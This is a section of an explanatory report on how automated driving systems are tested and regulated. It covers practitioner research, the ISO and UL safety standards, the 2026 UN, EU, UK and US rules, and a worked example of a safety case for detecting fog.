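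### What developers use and lack

Practitioners also struggle to decide when they have tested enough. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 people involved in testing automated driving at one large carmaker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions, and a group of five rated these from 1 to 5. The two rated highest, both at 4.4, were how an end-to-end design changes the way a company should test and how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. The next, at 4.2, was how to check that a simulation is credible.

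Song and colleagues then searched for research on the top two questions. They screened 1,389 papers and found 17 relevant ones. Sixteen describe ways to generate difficult situations, and only one addresses completeness. Its method starts from skills such as changing lanes, finds real examples of each and generates plausible variations. The practitioners considered this useful, but they still had no way to set a coverage target or relate coverage to safety.

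The company already uses recorded driving and some of the statistical methods for estimating rare failures. However, many of its test situations are recordings that engineers cannot freely search or change. Its systems also do not yet support large-scale simulation with arbitrary changes. Staff wanted a common way to compare the many search methods, and worried that some generate situations no car would meet. They doubted the value of tiny pixel changes but took a patterned T-shirt attack seriously, because they had seen cases where ordinary clothing colours caused the perception system to miss all or part of a pedestrian.

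Another question on the list, scored 3.8, was how to reuse safety evidence when a company often retrains its networks and updates its cars. This is the problem with the 3/N rule in practice, and Waymo's August release shows why it matters. None of the 12 questions is about whether a system can recognise its own uncertainty. Four people at one company wrote the list, so its omissions are weak evidence about the industry. But the company's staff could answer all 12 questions and still not know how often their system is confidently wrong.

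## What do safety standards and regulators require developers to show?

Standards and regulators mostly require developers to argue, with evidence, that a driving system is safe enough, and let them choose most of the tests. Some rules also require the system to respond safely when conditions go beyond its operational design domain (ODD), which depends on the system detecting the change. But the rules generally don't state how often a system may miss this change, so developers have to propose a figure and defend it.

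### Broken parts and inadequate ones

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers harm from malfunctions, such as a broken camera heater that lets ice cover the lens. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't see the road through fog.

Under ISO 26262, developers start with hazards at the level of the whole car. They grade each serious hazard from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work, according to how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid it. The standard recommends fault injection, most strongly for grade D, to check that safety mechanisms respond to faults.

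Aravantinos and Schlicht explain how developers could treat an uncertainty estimate as one of these mechanisms. Developers would list the faults that matter, find a way to detect each one and decide how the car should respond. "Missed object" would be too broad a category, since missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may have different consequences. A fault either occurs or does not, so a continuous uncertainty score is useful only if it helps decide whether a fault has occurred.

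The comparison with hardware is imperfect. Hardware can fail at random, so engineers measure its failure rate. Software normally repeats the same error on the same input, so engineers correct the error instead. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks fall between the two, because moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the result. But a worn part usually fails in one car at a time, while a whole fleet using the same network may fail to recognise the same fog.

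### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Fog in which tests show that the car slows in time | Fog that developers know the car fails to detect |
| **Unknown** | Untested fog that the car would handle safely | Untested fog that the car would fail to detect |

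The aim is to make both hazardous areas, known and unknown, as small as possible. Suppose a car's visibility monitor misclassifies low fog at dawn as pale road surface, and nobody has tested it in such fog. This scenario is unknown and hazardous. Once a test or a crash reveals it, the scenario is known, but the cars on the road are no safer. It stops being hazardous only when developers have changed the system and shown that the change works.

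Excluding dawn fog from the operational design domain solves the problem only if developers can keep the cars parked whenever fog is likely. Otherwise, a car that drives into the fog still has to detect it, which is what it failed to do.

Edge-case testing is the most direct way to find unknown hazards of this kind, and adversarial testing can show how easily the monitor is misled. Fault injection helps less because these hazards arise while every component is working. Testing cannot establish how many hazards remain undiscovered, although the rate at which new kinds appear gives some indication.

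### Safety cases and machine learning

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case and lists topics it must cover, but doesn't prescribe a set of road tests or a pass mark. It also requires developers to track, after deployment, whether the argument's assumptions still hold. If the argument is based on the monitor missing one fog bank in 100, and the fleet's records show that it misses three, the developer has to revise the argument or the system.

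ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It extends the safety argument to cover data, so developers have to consider whether the training and test images represent the conditions in which the car will drive. They can include out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimates in the safety case, but the specification sets no maximum calibration error. Developers still have to show that the uncertainty estimates detect the errors that affect safety.

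These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. Under the first, UN Regulation No. 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. The second, a global technical regulation, is for countries to write into their own law, including those where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

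Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance on interpreting the rules may not be ready for adoption until March 2027. Authorities could therefore receive their first applications before they have agreed what counts as good evidence.

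According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the developer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass marks. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions on testing, which require developers to cover normal, critical and failure situations, including some in which the system must start a fallback. Developers must also show "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and explain the measures and targets they used. A system that cannot detect the edge of its ODD would probably fail many of these tests.

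The approval authority assesses whether the combined results from simulation, test tracks and real roads support the safety case. Under the regulation, a developer probably cannot rely on mileage alone. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, claims that miles driven do not count as evidence at all, but this seems too strong because road tests are one of the three required sources.

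### Supervised systems

A separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), applies to supervised (Level 2) systems. It states that such a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions" and relies on the driver to compensate. It covers how the system behaves once it detects that it has reached its limits. But it defines the "active" mode as one in which the system "considers itself" to be within those limits, so a car that fails to detect a fog bank can stay active.

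In these requirements, "the system shall" means that the system must always comply, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances when it cannot comply. "Shall be designed to" applies where assessors can judge the design more easily than the performance. Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must monitor the system in use.

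The public may learn little from an approval. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised system in April 2026, but Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. So outsiders can't check how the authority assessed the cameras' ability to recognise fog or glare.

The Netherlands has asked the EU to extend the approval to all member states. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) reports that the agenda for the EU committee's meeting on 6 October listed a discussion of the request but no vote. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the vote had still not taken place by 1 December and might be held on 15 December.

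### Approval in the EU and the UK

The EU already has its own approval rules for some driverless vehicles. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Like the ISO standards, it distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain and sunlight.

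Manufacturers must explain how the system stays safe when conditions exceed its ODD, and which normal, critical and failure scenarios they chose for testing. The definition of critical scenarios includes edge cases and gives low sun shining into a camera as an example. Approval authorities or their technical services then assess the system. Neither these definitions nor the UN provisions that Foretellix quotes mention adversarial attacks on perception.

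The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be capable of driving safely and legally in the places and circumstances for which the government authorises it. The Act contains no list of tests and no separate test of whether the car can detect the limits of its ODD. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Shoosmiths expects the UN rules to play a central role in the technical requirements for approval. The government aims to implement the full regulatory system in the second half of 2027.

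The Act also changes who is responsible when a car fails to detect a fog bank. If the car can hand control back to a person, that person is generally not criminally liable for how it drives until the car has signalled them to take over and they have had time to respond. Under the UN regulation on supervised systems, the driver is responsible throughout.

### Self-certification in the US

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights. They do not require a manufacturer to prove that an automated driving system can detect fog or the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), or to run adversarial, fault-injection or edge-case tests on the system. States can add their own permit rules.

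Federal oversight of driving software therefore comes mostly after deployment, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. A vehicle can meet every standard and still have a safety defect that requires a recall. The Zoox smoke recall and NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor both involved problems discovered on public roads.

The new UN rules will not automatically change this, because each country in the relevant agreement is expected to consider adopting the global regulation but can decline by giving its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

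The table compares the main requirements.

| Rules | Limits of the system | Who checks before use | Tests named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Tests must cover the ODD's boundaries and fallbacks | Approval authority | Critical and failure situations |
| EU driverless vehicle rules | Manufacturer must explain the response beyond the ODD | Approval authority or its technical service | Edge cases and failure scenarios |
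| UK Act | No separate detection test | Government | None in the Act |
| US federal rules | No specific requirement | Manufacturer | None for driving software |
| UN Regulation No. 171 (supervised) | System may miss some conditions; driver must compensate | Approval authority | Track and road tests |

### A safety case for fog

Suppose a developer has to show that a driverless car can detect a loss of visibility and respond in time. "Visibility" here means the distance at which the car reliably detects a stopped vehicle, which may differ from how far a person can see. The numbers below are invented.

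The car travels at 20 m/s (45 mph), takes half a second to react to an obstacle and brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed v, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5v + v² / 10

This gives 50 metres at 20 m/s and 30 metres at 15 m/s. As the car drives into the worst fog bank in its ODD, visibility falls by 5 metres each second until it reaches 30 metres.

The **claim** is that the car starts to slow within two seconds of visibility falling below 60 metres, and can always stop within the distance it can see. At the end of those two seconds, visibility is 50 metres, the shortest distance at which 20 m/s is safe. If the car then slows to 15 m/s at 1.5 m/s², its stopping distance stays below the visibility as it slows, and 15 m/s is safe for the rest of the fog bank.

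The argument divides this claim into parts that testers can check separately. The monitor must raise an alarm within 1.5 seconds, and the planner must start slowing the car within another half second. The response must also work if a sensor or the monitor fails. Real fog banks must not thicken faster than the developer assumed. If visibility fell by 10 metres each second, the car would have only one second to respond.

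The **evidence** comes from each family of tests and from real driving.

| Source | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-case tests | The car responds in time in all 300 simulated fog banks | It could still be late in up to 1% of them, and real fog may differ |
| Fault injection | A 0.7-second delay in the monitor's data raises the total response time from 1.6 to 2.3 seconds | Other faults may occur at the same time |
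| Adversarial tests | A faint pattern of glare keeps the monitor silent in thick fog | Nobody knows how often similar glare occurs |
| Real driving | The car responds in time in 58 of 60 fog banks | Few of them were as thick as the worst case |

The fault injection result contradicts the claim, so the developer has to change the system. One solution is to make the planner slow the vehicle whenever the monitor's data are too old, without waiting for an alarm. The developer would then repeat the test with the same delay and with others.

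The two late responses in real fog could be due to chance, or the simulated fog may be too easy to detect. If the true rate were 1%, two or more late responses in 60 fog banks would happen about 12% of the time. Running the simulator with the conditions from those two drives would help to tell which explanation is right.

Even a 1% failure rate could matter in a large fleet. If each car meets such a fog bank once in 1,000 hours, it responds late once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a late response about every three days. Most would be harmless because the road ahead would be clear. But the developer can't assume that stopped vehicles are as rare in fog as elsewhere, because fog causes crashes that leave vehicles in the road.

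The company also needs a way to find cases the monitor missed after deployment, since data saved only after alarms would not include them. It could compare the monitor's output with weather reports, or look for vehicles that the car detected unusually late. When visibility is below 30 metres, the car may have to stop, and another vehicle could hit it from behind, so the company would need a separate argument for those conditions.

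### Prescribed tests or a free choice of methods

The case for prescribed tests is that developers who choose their own scenarios and targets can choose ones that suit their system, even unintentionally. Two companies might both report 95% coverage even though one tested only light fog. Regulation No. 185 requires developers to have a coverage target, but the engineers whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no established way to set one. A standard fog test would at least give authorities comparable results, and the public would know which test a car had passed.

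Some governments may add more detail to the UN draft. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

If regulators prescribe specific tests, developers may tune their systems to pass them. A monitor could learn to recognise the artificial fog at an approved test track and still miss low fog at dawn. Systems also fail in different ways, so a test that is difficult for a camera may reveal little about a car that relies on radar. Regulation No. 171 moved away from separate requirements for each use, partly to accommodate the growing variety of driver assistance systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar choice in the new global rules, which emphasise the safety case over a single performance threshold.

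Supporters of the new rules emphasise different points. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomes requirements that are uniform but do not favour a particular technology. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

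A regulator could combine the two approaches by letting developers choose their methods but requiring them all to report the same few results. For fog, these could include the share of fog banks missed, the delay before each alarm and the number of false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla for figures like these only after a series of crashes. To make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the tests, the regulator could also run some tests itself and keep the exact fog conditions secret until the day. Companies and regulators would first have to agree on what counts as a missed fog bank, because a monitor that performs very well in thick fog may miss most fog that is thinner but still too thick for a fast-moving car to stop in time.
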